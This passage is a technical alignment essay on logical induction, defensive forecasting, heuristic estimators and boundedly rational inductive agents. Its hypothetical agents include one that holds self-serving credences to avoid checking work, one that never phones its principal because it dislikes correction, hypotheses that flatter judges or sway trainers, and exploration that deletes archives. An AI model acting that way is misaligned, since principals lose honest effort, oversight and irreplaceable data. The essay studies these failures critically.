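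One can also think of each test as a trader that buys Φⱼ shares at price pₜ. With a single test and M = 1, the trader can gain at most √T dollars, which is 100 dollars after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 dollars after a million. The bound therefore allows winnings to grow without limit, which would violate the criterion if the trader's losses stayed limited. But the maximum average gain per round falls from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent.

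In the betting game described earlier, the forecaster does better, since the sceptic never gains anything. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a version of this result that isn't limited to yes-or-no events. But against a sceptic who always buys, the forecaster could succeed by announcing 1 every time. The tests prevent this because they count errors in both directions.

### When a finite record can fail

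The error on a finite record can exceed the bound M/√T, although no finite record can violate the criterion. The agent that kept a credence of 0.05 while the fast method was wrong on 30 percent of invoices is an example. Its error on the test that counts every invoice equally is 0.25, which is above 1/√T from the 17th invoice on. Bad luck doesn't excuse this error, because a defensive forecaster would have stayed within the bound on any sequence of outcomes.

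A breach doesn't prove dishonesty, though. The honest agent in that example used the fraction of errors so far as its credence, and had seen 5 errors in 100 invoices before the rate rose to 30 percent. If its credences were right on average over those 100 invoices, its average error, counted from the first of them, peaks at about 9 percentage points. That average is above 1/√T from about the 170th invoice to about the 16,000th, then falls back within the bound. The agent adapted slowly because it gave old invoices as much weight as new ones. The self-serving agent's error stays at 25 percentage points however many audits it sees.

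*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork et al., 2020) gives another way to define a limited set of tests. A distinguisher is a procedure that takes a case and an outcome and outputs 1 or 0. The outcome is either real or simulated, with simulated outcomes drawn at random using the predictor's own probability. The predictor passes if, for every distinguisher in a chosen class, the chance of outputting 1 differs between real and simulated outcomes by at most ε. For example, a distinguisher might output 1 for long invoices with wrong answers. If these make up 10 percent of real cases but 4 percent of simulated ones, the gap is 0.06, and the predictor fails for ε = 0.05.

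If the class of distinguishers contained all efficient computations, no scientist could refute the predictor by observation alone. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) defines the basic version of outcome indistinguishability so that distinguishers have no access to the predictor. They therefore can't single out the cases in which an agent was 99 percent sure unless other features identify those cases. Stronger versions give distinguishers that access.

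Perdomo and Recht prove that defensive forecasts pass a test of this kind for any measure whose value changes by a weighted sum of the listed tests when the outcome changes from 0 to 1. If the weights are 3 and 4, the gap between the measure's average on the real outcomes and its expected average under the forecasts is at most 5M/√T, where 5 = √(3² + 4²).

### What a fixed list misses

This approach is less general mainly because someone has to think of the tests. Suppose the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the forecaster has only the test that counts every round equally. Its forecasts are then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so it is certain and wrong every time, even though its average forecast equals the average outcome after any even number of rounds. Another test that counted only rounds following a 1 would detect the mistake. The logical induction criterion doesn't require anyone to think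 of tests, because it covers every pattern that an efficiently computable trader could bet on.

Defensive forecasting also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast, and slow programs often don't finish in time. The method forecasts one series of outcomes, whereas a logical inductor prices every sentence and learns how sentences are related.

The bound doesn't settle the case of the archive either. After one round with M = 1, it allows an error of 1, so a single false credence of 0.99 can't violate it. Suppose instead that the agent forecasts whether each of many backups is complete and gives a credence of 0.99 in a tenth of the cases. Deleting archives at that credence is worthwhile on average only if at least 50/51 of those backups are complete, so the share that are complete can fall short of 0.99 by at most about 0.0096. A test that counted only those cases would average this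 shortfall over all the forecasts, so the largest acceptable error would be about 0.00096. With M = 1, the agent would need about 1.1 million forecasts to guarantee this. This is the worst case, and a good forecaster might do well much sooner. But even after 1.1 million forecasts, the guarantee would cover only the average of about 108,000 deletions, any one of which could still destroy an archive.

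## Beliefs about questions that are never settled

Some questions are eventually settled. For example, someone who needs an old archive will find out whether its backup was complete. Other questions can stay open forever, either because no observation bears on them or because the reasoner's theory can neither prove nor refute the sentence that states them. Logicians call such a sentence undecidable. An example is the general rule that the slow program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every number, when the theory proves each case but can't settle the rule itself. A bet on this rule never pays out, which raises the question of whether traders can influence its price.

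### Arbitrage without payouts

Beliefs about questions that are never settled affect whether an AI meets the non-exploitability criterion, because the criterion values shares by plausible worlds and not by payouts. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, contrast this with a simpler market where a share pays a dollar once someone proves its sentence. That market would only forecast provability, so an undecidable sentence and its negation would both end up worthless. In logical induction, a share of φ and a share of "not φ" are together worth exactly a dollar in every plausible world, so a trader who buys both for less gains even if no proof ever appears.

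According to the online post *market logic i*, an early draft of the theory had an explicit rule that anyone who held equal amounts of φ and "not φ" could exchange them for cash. The post's author objects that either version builds classical logic into the market, so the theory gives no independent support for classical probability. Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the prices of φ and "not φ" must sum to a dollar only on the assumption that "φ or not φ" holds.

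In the standard version, Limit Coherence also covers undecidable sentences. So if the theory proves that φ implies ψ, and a reasoner's credence in φ settles at 0.3, its credence in ψ must settle at 0.3 or higher.

### Neither 0 nor 1

Garrabrant and colleagues' Non-Dogmatism theorem adds a second constraint. If the theory doesn't prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1, and if it doesn't refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

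The second half can be shown with a trader that starts with one dollar and spends up to 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for a dollar. Since the theory never refutes φ, there is always a plausible world where φ is true and each share is worth a dollar. The trader would therefore exploit the market even though none of its shares ever paid out.

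If the theory can't refute the rule about prg either, the reasoner's credence in the rule must converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But its credence in each case goes to 1, and so does its credence that the first million cases all obey the rule. So in the limit, a reasoner could be certain of every case but have a credence of only 0.6 in the rule. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh count this loose connection between a general claim and its cases among logical induction's main limitations.

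How close to 0 or 1 a credence may settle depends on how complex the sentence is. For every logical inductor there is a constant C above zero such that, if the theory doesn't refute φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out φ. Similarly, P∞(φ) is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory doesn't prove φ. Each extra bit of complexity halves the minimum distance from 0 or 1.

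Suppose a principal has a thousand yes-or-no wishes that nobody will ever learn. A reasoner that treated the answers as independent coin tosses would give any complete list of them a credence of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a 60-bit program can write out the claim that every answer is yes, a logical inductor's credence in that claim must settle at a value of at least C/2⁶⁰. That is far more than 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, but if the constant C is 1, it is still less than one in a quintillion, so the bound rules out very few credences that an agent might find convenient.

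### Two agents that never agree

Between these bounds, the criterion allows almost any credence in a single undecidable sentence φ. The 2016 paper doesn't prove this, but it follows from adding one trader to the paper's algorithm. Each day, the extra trader buys 0.3 − p shares of φ, where p is that day's price and a negative number is a sale. The algorithm sets prices at which the extra trader and the trading firm together gain at most $1 in total. The firm can lose at most $2, so the extra trader can gain at most $3 in any plausible world.

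Each purchase or sale the extra trader makes at price p has an expected gain of (0.3 − p)², as judged by someone with credence 0.3 in φ. The sum of these expected gains is a weighted average of the trader's total gain if φ is true and its total gain if φ is false. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, so the sum never exceeds 3 dollars. If the price kept returning to 0.2, each return would add a cent, and the sum would eventually pass that limit. The price therefore converges to 0.3.

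The market still meets the criterion. The extra trader can lose at most 7 dollars if φ is true, because 0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 3 = 0, and less if φ is false. The firm can therefore gain at most 8 dollars, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. If the extra trader stops once the deductive process settles φ, the altered algorithm meets even the universal version of the criterion. Replacing 0.3 with 0.7 gives another algorithm that meets it and disagrees with the first forever.

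Suppose two agents work for an elderly novelist. Every day each agent drafts a letter for her, and the next morning she says whether she likes it. Each agent must also recommend whether to publish her diaries after her death. Nothing she has said or written settles whether she would want this if she had thought it through. Publication has utility 10 if she would want it and −10 if she wouldn't, and keeping the diaries private has utility 0.

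Because she answers questions about the letters, Unbiasedness From Feedback rules out a lasting average error in either agent's credences about them. Once she has answered about a letter, both agents also come to agree about it. But they may still have credences of 0.3 and 0.7 that she would want the diaries published. The first then expects publication to have a utility of −4 and recommends against it, while the second expects 4 and recommends it. Both can meet the belief condition and the choice condition, so by the candidate definition both are trying honestly. This would be true even if the first agent's developer had picked 0.3 to save the agent the work of editing the diaries.

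More evidence about the novelist may not make the agents' credences converge. Suppose she always removes private details from the letters. This seems relevant to the diaries, but it doesn't settle what she would want for them, so the extra trader still keeps the first agent's credence at 0.3.

### Wishes that only one answer could settle

A finite record can settle some claims about a principal's wishes in only one direction. It could confirm that she will one day regret selling the house but could never refute it, and so it could refute the claim that she will never regret the sale but could never confirm it. It can neither confirm nor refute the claim that, from some day on, she will never regret the sale again.

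Checking a never-settled claim against the record so far does not reliably show what it is worth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. The claim is false, but it seems true if one looks only at numbers up to a million, because a million qualifies, and the same happens at every other cut-off. They also prove that, once claims may alternate "for some" and "for every" four times, no computable rule can assign each claim a daily value that approaches a dollar if the claim is true and zero if it is false.

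One proposal is to have traders bet on a game instead. For the claim about the largest number, a Verifier first names a finite set of candidates, such as 10 and 1,000. A Falsifier then names a finite set of challenges, such as 1,001, and wins if these defeat all the candidates. The price of the claim is what traders will pay to play as the Verifier. For the house, the Verifier would have to name some days by which the regrets might have ended. The price may differ from anyone's credence in the claim, since a claim can be true even if nobody can find the right candidate. The method also doesn't help with the diaries, because no observation could decide who had won.

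### Evidence chosen by an interested party

The novelist's nephew, who would receive the royalties, tells the agents about remarks of hers that favor publishing the diaries. Every report is true, but he leaves out the remarks that weigh against publishing them.

The online essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows how misleading selective reporting can be. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time gives about 100 tails in 10,000 tosses. Suppose a reporter mentions only the tails, and a listener is trying to work out whether the coin favors heads or tails by 99 to 1. A listener who thinks the reporter is impartial will multiply the odds that it favors tails by 99 after every report. A listener who knows that only tails are reported will conclude that the coin favors heads, because a coin that favored tails would have produced about 9,900 reports.

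An agent should therefore take account of both the remark and the fact that the nephew reported it. This requires beliefs about how he chooses what to report. Demski has argued that no computable Bayesian listener can do this perfectly in general. In a simple version of the problem, suppose a program computes a listener's credences, which obey the probability rules. The listener gives a credence above zero to the hypothesis that a speaker is honest and will state every theorem of Peano arithmetic, one after another. Conditional on that hypothesis, the listener must be certain of every theorem, since the speaker will state it, and must give credence 0 to every refuted sentence. No program can compute such credences, just as none can compute the limiting prices P∞.

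Demski accepted a commenter's summary of the problem, which is that you can't update perfectly on both a claim and the fact that Carol made it, because to know why she made it you might have to know everything she will say in the future.

A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because its daily credences need not fully obey the probability rules. It can also learn how far to trust a source whose claims it can later check. If the nephew also predicts which letters his aunt will like, her answers show how reliable he is on that subject. But the inductor never gets answers about the diaries. The nephew could be honest about the letters for years, then use his reputation to mislead the agents about the diaries.

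### A trader with an agenda

A trader inside the market could do something similar. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, each trader's loss limit applies to its net losses, so a trader that has made money on settled questions can risk its winnings on unsettled ones. Suppose a trader has won 1,000 dollars by predicting the novelist's answers about letters, and then buys shares in "she would want the diaries published" whenever they cost less than 90 cents. The sellers have only 100 dollars between them. At 90 cents they risk 10 cents on each share, so they can sell at most 1,000 shares, and the buyer can take them all for 900 dollars. The price can then stay near 90 cents until sellers with more money arrive, and no answer from the novelist will ever show that the buyer was wrong.

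The online post *complete feedback* raises the closely related worry that a system that gets feedback on only some of its claims will always contain undesirable hypotheses that the feedback can't rule out. One such hypothesis predicts well by modelling what a human judge would conclude instead of what is true. Another influences the trainer to reward the claims that the hypothesis bets on.

As a remedy, the post proposes letting the trainer add any trader to the market. An added trader can cancel another's influence by calculating the other's trades and making the opposite ones. The post's author considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient, because the trainer must still recognise which traders to oppose. A commenter doubted the wisdom of editing a system against its own learning process, which may find a way around the edit. That objection is weaker for unsettled questions, because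 there is no later evidence against the edit. But the lack of evidence also means that the resulting credence reflects the trainer's opinion and not anything the market has learned.

The market also cannot distinguish such an edit from evidence. *Market logic i* notes that a rich enough trader within the market can hold a price steady by opposing every attempt to move it, and treats outside evidence as coming from an arbitrarily rich trader. Hobson (2023) raised a similar idea in *What happens with logical induction when*, and Mark Xu tentatively agreed that programs with unlimited money could more or less replace the deductive process.

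If each question had its own account, traders could not use winnings on letters to bet on diaries. However, a trader that buys both φ and "not φ" needs a single account, because each purchase looks risky on its own. Splitting the accounts could therefore weaken the arbitrage that keeps related credences consistent.

### Judging a credence by its arguments

Without a betting record, one can still ask whether an agent had good reasons for its credence. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) consider how to formalize this using a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a mathematical claim or quantity, together with a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it gives an estimate even when the arguments are inconclusive, and further arguments may change the estimate.

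Many such arguments rely on the presumption of independence. If you have estimates of X and Y but know nothing about how they are related, you estimate their product as

E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y).

For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into strings of 256 bits. There are too many 256-bit inputs (2²⁵⁶) to check whether any of them produces an output of all zeros. If the output bits are unbiased and independent, each input has a 1/2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. If the outputs for different inputs are also independent, the chance that at least one input does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

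New arguments can change such estimates considerably. Christiano and colleagues apply the method to Fermat's last theorem, treating it as unproved. They first estimate a 2.8 percent chance that two fourth powers of positive whole numbers ever add up to another fourth power. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3 percent, and noticing that any solution can be scaled up to produce others lowers it to 1.4 percent. Two further corrections raise it to 2.2 percent. For cubes, they first estimate that a solution almost certainly exists. The probability drops to zero when one notices that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and that there are no small ones.

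Heuristic arguments can constrain a credence in an undecidable sentence much more tightly than the criterion does. Suppose a function f gives 0 or 1 for every number, with no apparent pattern or bias, and consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1 percent of the first N values are 1. If the values behave like coin tosses, the claim is almost certainly true, but a proof would probably need some special structure in f. If there is no proof, a logical inductor may settle on a credence of 0.3, while a heuristic estimator that uses the coin-toss argument would give a credence near 1. Christiano and colleagues say that a logical inductor would not automatically give weight to such arguments, though it would learn to rely on them if their predictions kept proving accurate.

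Nobody has yet found a satisfactory general estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. The estimates should add up as averages do, agree with proofs, and stay the same if someone repeats an argument or adds an irrelevant one. Simple proposals fail badly, such as always guessing the midpoint of the range that the proofs allow. If A and B are each 0 or 1, this method estimates AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at a half each, so its estimates total 2 when the true total is always 1.

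An advocate who chooses which arguments to present can mislead even an ideal estimator. Suppose that 100 unknown quantities are each +1 or −1, and that they sum to 0, which the estimator doesn't know. If the advocate proves the values of the 50 positive ones and says nothing about the rest, the estimate of the sum moves from 0 to 50.

Later work from the center has made the requirements more precise and solved some special cases. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. In particular, its present estimate should match the estimate it expects to make after seeing more arguments, much as a logical inductor learns to expect no net change in its credences. The paper also describes obstacles to building an accurate estimator of this kind for two estimation problems. *Estimating the expected output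 of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a working method for simple neural networks with many units per layer and random, untrained weights. The method estimates the networks' average output from their structure, without running them on sample inputs, and needs much less computation than sampling.

All these estimators apply to quantities with an exact mathematical definition. To use one on the diaries, someone would first have to define what the novelist would want if she had thought it through, and the two agents might disagree about that definition too.

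## From reasonable beliefs to reasonable choices

As Levine points out, a delivery drone with a friendly goal is still unsafe if its map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone's first landing there at least reveals the error. If the map instead labels a good landing site as a highway, the drone never goes there, so it never observes anything that would correct the map.

An agent that chooses by expected utility must compare the outcomes of all its options, although it will take only one. It usually sees only the results of the option it takes, so its credences about the others can be badly wrong even if it meets the criterion. The invoice example avoided this difficulty because audits revealed whether the fast answer was right even when the agent had checked it.

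### Credences about actions not taken

The natural tool for comparing options is a conditional credence. The credence in φ given ψ is

P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ).

Garrabrant and colleagues cap this ratio at 1 because a reasoner's early prices may be inconsistent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio would be 12.

The Closure under Conditioning theorem states that replacing every price of a logical inductor with its price given ψ produces a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. The theorem also covers conditioning on one more sentence each day. For example, an inductor that starts with no axioms becomes an inductor for Peano arithmetic when conditioned on the axioms of arithmetic.

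Conditional credences therefore have all the good properties of ordinary ones, as long as the theory doesn't refute ψ. But an agent is a program, and "the agent takes option A today" is a claim about the program's output. If the agent takes option B, the deductive process will eventually refute that claim. If a refuted sentence is added to the theory, there are no plausible worlds from some day on, so no trader can make unlimited plausible gains, and any prices meet the criterion. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing about what would have followed from A.

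People often reason sensibly from false assumptions. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have answered that some elliptic curves are not modular. Now that the theorem has been proved, any statement follows logically from its negation, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues see reasons to hope that a logical inductor's conditional credences are sensible while a question is still open, but they have not proved this.

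### How a false belief protects itself

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant showed how this gap can lead an agent to make bad decisions. Every day an agent that prefers more money chooses between 5 dollars and 10 dollars. It takes the 5 if a logical inductor's expected utility is higher given the 5 than given the 10, and otherwise it takes the 10. Garrabrant described a logical inductor that causes this agent to end up always taking the 5.

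The construction gives most of the wealth to one trader, which bets that taking the 10 would be worthless. Its bets are conditional, so it loses nothing if the agent takes the 5. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the 10" costs 2 cents, and the rich trader's bets keep the market at a 10 percent credence that this choice would pay off. When a better-informed trader bids for a share in "the agent takes the 10 and it pays off", the rich trader sells it one for 0.2 cents and spends the money on a tenth of a share in "the agent takes the 10".

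If the agent takes the 5, both purchases are worthless. The better-informed trader has lost 0.2 cents, and the rich trader has broken even. If the agent took the 10, the rich trader would collect 10 cents and owe a dollar. But the agent doesn't take the 10, because the price that the rich trader maintains makes it look like a bad choice. The rich trader keeps its money and can do the same the next day.

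This agent is easy to fix, since it can prove that 10 dollars are worth more than 5. If the inductor's prices were always consistent with what had already been proved, the agent would choose correctly. This fix doesn't help an agent that can learn the consequences of its actions only from experience.

Suppose an agent receives an ambiguous request from its principal every day. It can guess what she means, which has a utility of 0.5, or phone her, which would have a utility of 1. But the agent believes a call would annoy her so much that its utility would be 0. So it never phones, and a trader that makes conditional bets against phoning never loses money. The agent can hold this belief, meet the logical induction criterion, and always choose the action with the highest expected utility. It is then trying honestly by the candidate definition, even if it has the belief only because it dislikes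 being corrected. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior protected a bad policy in the same way.

### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent take every action now and then. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an action whenever its credence that it will do so falls below some small number ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent must keep phoning its principal at least about once every hundred days on average. On those days the rich trader loses money, and the agent's expectation for phoning moves towards the truth. In the long run, the agent makes the better choice on about 99 percent of days.

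The obvious drawback is that the agent also takes its worst action about once in a hundred days. A subtler problem is that an action taken as an experiment may have different effects from the same action taken as a habit. For example, a random phone call always interrupts the principal, but she might keep nine o'clock free if she expected a call every morning. The agent would learn that random calls annoy her and wrongly conclude that it should never phone.

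In Garrabrant's example of this problem, the agent receives the money it takes plus 100 dollars times its credence that it will take the 5. With ε at 0.01, an agent that nearly always took the 5 would usually receive about 104 dollars a day, while one that nearly always took the 10 would usually receive about 11. But the agent can't predict when it will explore, so exploring doesn't change its credence. On any day, taking the 10 therefore earns 5 dollars more than taking the 5, so the agent learns to take the 10 and misses the larger reward.

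Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even when the predictor knows when the agent will explore. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss that the predictor doesn't. On heads, the agent gets a bonus of 100 dollars times the predictor's credence that it would have taken the 5 dollars on tails. An agent known to take the 5 on tails and the 10 on heads would average (5 + 110)/2 = 57.50 dollars, while one known to always take the 10 would average 10 dollars. But once the coin has landed tails, taking the 5 only loses money, so the agent learns to take the 10. An updateless agent would act on its credences from before the toss. Garrabrant didn't know how to make an agent do this when it has learned the result of a computation, because a logical inductor, unlike a Bayesian, has no prior to go back to.

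### Recommendations and promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for choices without first requiring credences. Each day, the agent picks one option from a finite list and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards the other options would have given. It is also myopic, in that the agent aims only at the current day's reward.

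In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld explained why choices need a different treatment from beliefs. A market can test a new trader with little risk by giving it a tiny budget, since its bets then barely move the prices. Similarly, you can ignore someone's predictions and still keep track of whether they come true. But if someone advises you to exercise more and you ignore the advice, you never find out whether it was good.

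In place of traders, the theory has hypotheses. A hypothesis is a procedure that gives two outputs each day, a recommended option and a promise, which is the reward it predicts if the agent follows the recommendation. The agent also gives two outputs, its choice and an estimate of its reward. Let eₜ be the agent's estimate on day t, rₜ its reward, and hₜ the promise of some hypothesis. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

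- No overestimation: the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T days is at most zero in the limit as T grows.
- Coverage: for each hypothesis in the class, either hₜ exceeds eₜ on only finitely many days, or the hypothesis has a bad record. Its record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over a set of test days, on which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. On the days when hₜ exceeds eₜ, this record must go to minus infinity.

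The agent may therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis's high promises only if it keeps testing that hypothesis and finds the promises false. It needn't test a hypothesis that promises no more than the agent already expects. The class usually contains every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit, such as a fixed multiple of t² steps on day t.

The agent that never phones fails this standard. One hypothesis recommends phoning every day and promises a reward of 1, more than the agent's estimate of 0.5. The agent has to test it, and each test gives exactly the promised reward, so the record stays at zero. To meet the coverage condition, the agent must raise its estimate to 1 on all but finitely many days. The first condition then requires its average reward to approach 1, so it must phone on nearly all days.

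Either condition would be easy to satisfy alone. An agent that always estimated 0 would never overestimate, and one that always estimated 1 would never see a promise higher than its estimate.

The promises also prevent unfair comparisons between hypotheses. Suppose the options are amounts of money, and one hypothesis always recommends the largest. If the agent tested this hypothesis on days when every amount was small, its average reward would look worse than that of an inferior hypothesis tested on days when the amounts were large. Comparing each reward with that day's promise avoids this problem.

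### An auction of hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account, recommends a choice and promises a reward. It bids the promised amount, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, and the agent then follows the highest bidder among the rest.

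A good hypothesis may have bad luck at first, so every hypothesis also receives a daily allowance. The total each one receives must grow without limit, while the average amount handed out per day across all hypotheses must go to zero. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) dollars on day n. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. After 1,000 days that allowance is about 12.3 dollars, so the agent's estimates have been too high by at most about 1.2 cents a day on average.

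The allowance that gives this accuracy also makes testing slow. Suppose the agent's estimate stays at 50 cents. The third hypothesis on the list can outbid it after about 50 days, but the tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹ days unless it wins money in the meantime. If the allowance were 1/(√n × i²) dollars instead, the tenth hypothesis would need only about 660 days. But the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 days would rise to about 10 cents, since more money would go to bad hypotheses.

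The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses. If the hypotheses may take a multiple of n² steps, the agent needs only slightly more. An auction only has to find the highest bid, which is much faster than logical induction's search for prices. But a BRIA can't be as fast as its hypotheses, except in trivial cases. If it were, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

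### What these agents learn to choose

Suppose each decision includes an option guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount, and efficient programs can identify the option and calculate the amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then, in the limit, at least the average of these guaranteed amounts. This holds even when the rewards depend on the agent's own program. For example, option A might pay 50 cents, while option B pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses A and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would face a contradiction, because knowing that it would choose A would make B the better choice. A BRIA learns to take the 50 cents on nearly all days.

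A similar theorem covers pseudorandom lotteries. A series of payoffs is pseudorandom with given means if no program that runs within a set time limit can select days in advance on which the payoffs differ, on average, from their means. If an option pays off in this way whenever the agent takes it, and the agent runs within the same time limit, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of the means.

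For example, let an agent choose each day between a sure payment and a ticket worth a dollar if the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7. Assume that these digits are random in the required sense and that one in ten is a 7. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents gains about a cent per test, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 9 cents or more. The same argument works for any promise below 10 cents. Another hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The agent must therefore learn to take the ticket when the sure payment is below 10 cents and refuse it when the payment is above 10 cents.

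It learns this only in the sense that mistakes become rare. A logical inductor's credence in the nth such claim on day n approaches 0.1. Oesterheld said on the AXRP podcast that a BRIA asked to name a price would give every available answer infinitely often, though it would come to give the same answer on nearly all days.

Oesterheld and colleagues also argue for their standard over regret, which can penalise an agent for doing well. Suppose an agent picks option A with probability p and option B otherwise. A pays 1/4 + p/2, and B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always picks A gets 0.75, and one that always picks B gets 0.25. But if regret is measured with the payments held fixed, the agent that always picks A has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid that much more, while the agent that always picks B has none. A BRIA learns to pick A. A measure of regret that let the payments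 change with the policy would avoid this objection.

### Games between agents

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other every day. Suppose each gets 60 cents if both cooperate and 20 cents if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a dollar and the cooperator gets nothing. Either player can guarantee itself at least 20 cents by defecting.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for BRIAs. If a pattern of play gives both players more than they could secure with a fixed action, there are BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, when two BRIAs play each other, each averages at least what it could secure with a fixed action, provided their hypothesis classes include the simplest hypotheses.

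To get cooperation, suppose both agents always estimate their reward at 50 cents and cooperate on 98 percent of days without testing any hypotheses. On the other days, chosen at random, one agent tests hypotheses that predict more than 50 cents while the other defects. Each test earns at most 20 cents, at least 30 cents less than the agents' estimate, so the agents may reject these hypotheses. Their average reward is above 58 cents, so they don't overestimate their rewards either.

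This shows only that cooperation is possible. Exact copies learn to cooperate, because a hypothesis that wins one auction by recommending defection wins the other too, and both agents then get just 20 cents. But in Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. Oesterheld was unsure whether cooperation could arise without tuning the two agents to match.

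The cooperative agents reject hypotheses after testing them only in bad conditions, which an agent might also do for selfish reasons. For example, it could test phoning only at night, when the principal is asleep, and conclude that phoning never works. But another hypothesis could recommend phoning by day and promise nothing at night. Tests at night can't count against that hypothesis, so the agent would have to phone by day. Rejecting hypotheses through unfair tests works only if no hypothesis in the class can distinguish the unfair days from the others, as in the game, where the unfair days are random.

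### The principal's utility as the reward

One could say that an agent tries honestly if it is a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) whose reward is its principal's utility, though Oesterheld and colleagues don't discuss alignment. This definition replaces the candidate definition's two conditions with a standard for the agent's choices and estimates, so nobody has to find its credences about everything else.

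In the invoice example, let a checked answer be worth 0.9, an unchecked right answer 1 and an unchecked wrong answer 0. Since 30 percent of the fast answers are wrong, skipping the check is worth 0.7 on average. Suppose every agent occasionally tries the other option. The checking agent, whose credence in an error was 12 percent, now passes if it estimates its reward correctly. This answers Kosoy's complaint that traders could exploit the agent even though its principal lost nothing.

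The two agents that usually skip the check fail in different ways. The one with a credence of 5 percent overestimates its reward because of a false belief, expecting 0.95 and getting about 0.7. The one with a credence of 30 percent estimates its reward correctly, but its motive leads it to keep rejecting the correct hypothesis that checking earns 0.9. The distinction isn't always this clear, since the agent that wrongly feared phoning also failed the coverage condition.

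The standard can also require pointless tests. An agent that always checked its answers would fail because it never tested a hypothesis that recommends skipping the check and promises a reward of 1. The checks already show that this promise is false, but the definition counts only what happens when the agent follows the recommendation.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent must observe its reward after every choice, and nobody will ever observe whether the novelist would have wanted her diaries published. If the reward were the principal's rating instead, the agent would have to test hypotheses that recommend flattering the principal, and follow them if the ratings were as high as predicted.

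Myopia also makes a BRIA poorly suited to serving someone. If an option gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards of the next thousand days, a BRIA still learns to take it. Oesterheld suggested having hypotheses predict the total of later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. But a hypothesis with a good hundred-day plan would then have to account in its prediction for the possibility that a bad hypothesis outbids it on day 50.

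Selling a whole plan in a single auction creates a new problem. Suppose a plan will pay 15 or 5 dollars depending on a coin toss, for an average of 10. If the rules force the owner to sell to anyone who offers more than 10 dollars, a rival can wait for the toss and buy the plan only when it will pay 15. The owner then gets either about 10 dollars or 5, so the plan is worth only 7.50 to its first buyer. The agent may therefore choose a worse plan worth 8 dollars. Without forced sales, a hypothesis that was rich at the start could buy plans covering long stretches of the future and keep better hypotheses out.

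### Tests that can't be undone

The requirement to test hypotheses is most dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must decide every day whether to delete another of its principal's archives, and one hypothesis recommends deleting without checking the backup and predicts the highest possible reward. To be a BRIA, the agent must either follow this recommendation infinitely often or estimate the highest reward for its own choices on nearly every day, which is justified only if it nearly always receives that reward. Oesterheld acknowledged that such an agent will follow even a completely disastrous hypothesis every once in a while.

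A smaller allowance makes such tests rarer, but the first one may destroy the only copy of something. The theory also gives no extra weight to permanent damage. Each day's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a myopic agent ignores how today's test affects later days. A test could end the principal's business, leaving the agent no later days on which to use what it learned.

In ordinary life, trying to avoid harm includes refusing such a test. An assistant who has heard that the principal may be allergic to nuts doesn't serve nuts to find out, but relies on other evidence, such as medical records or what happened to other people. Logical induction can use this kind of evidence because its traders bet on claims about the world and not only on the agent's own rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors combined with random or pseudorandom choices could be used to build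 BRIAs, and they ask whether their criterion could be changed to require coherent beliefs as well. Neither step would by itself remove the requirement to test.

The principal could instead leave dangerous options off the daily list, since a BRIA tests only what is on it. But someone must then decide which options are too dangerous to try, using beliefs about actions nobody has taken.

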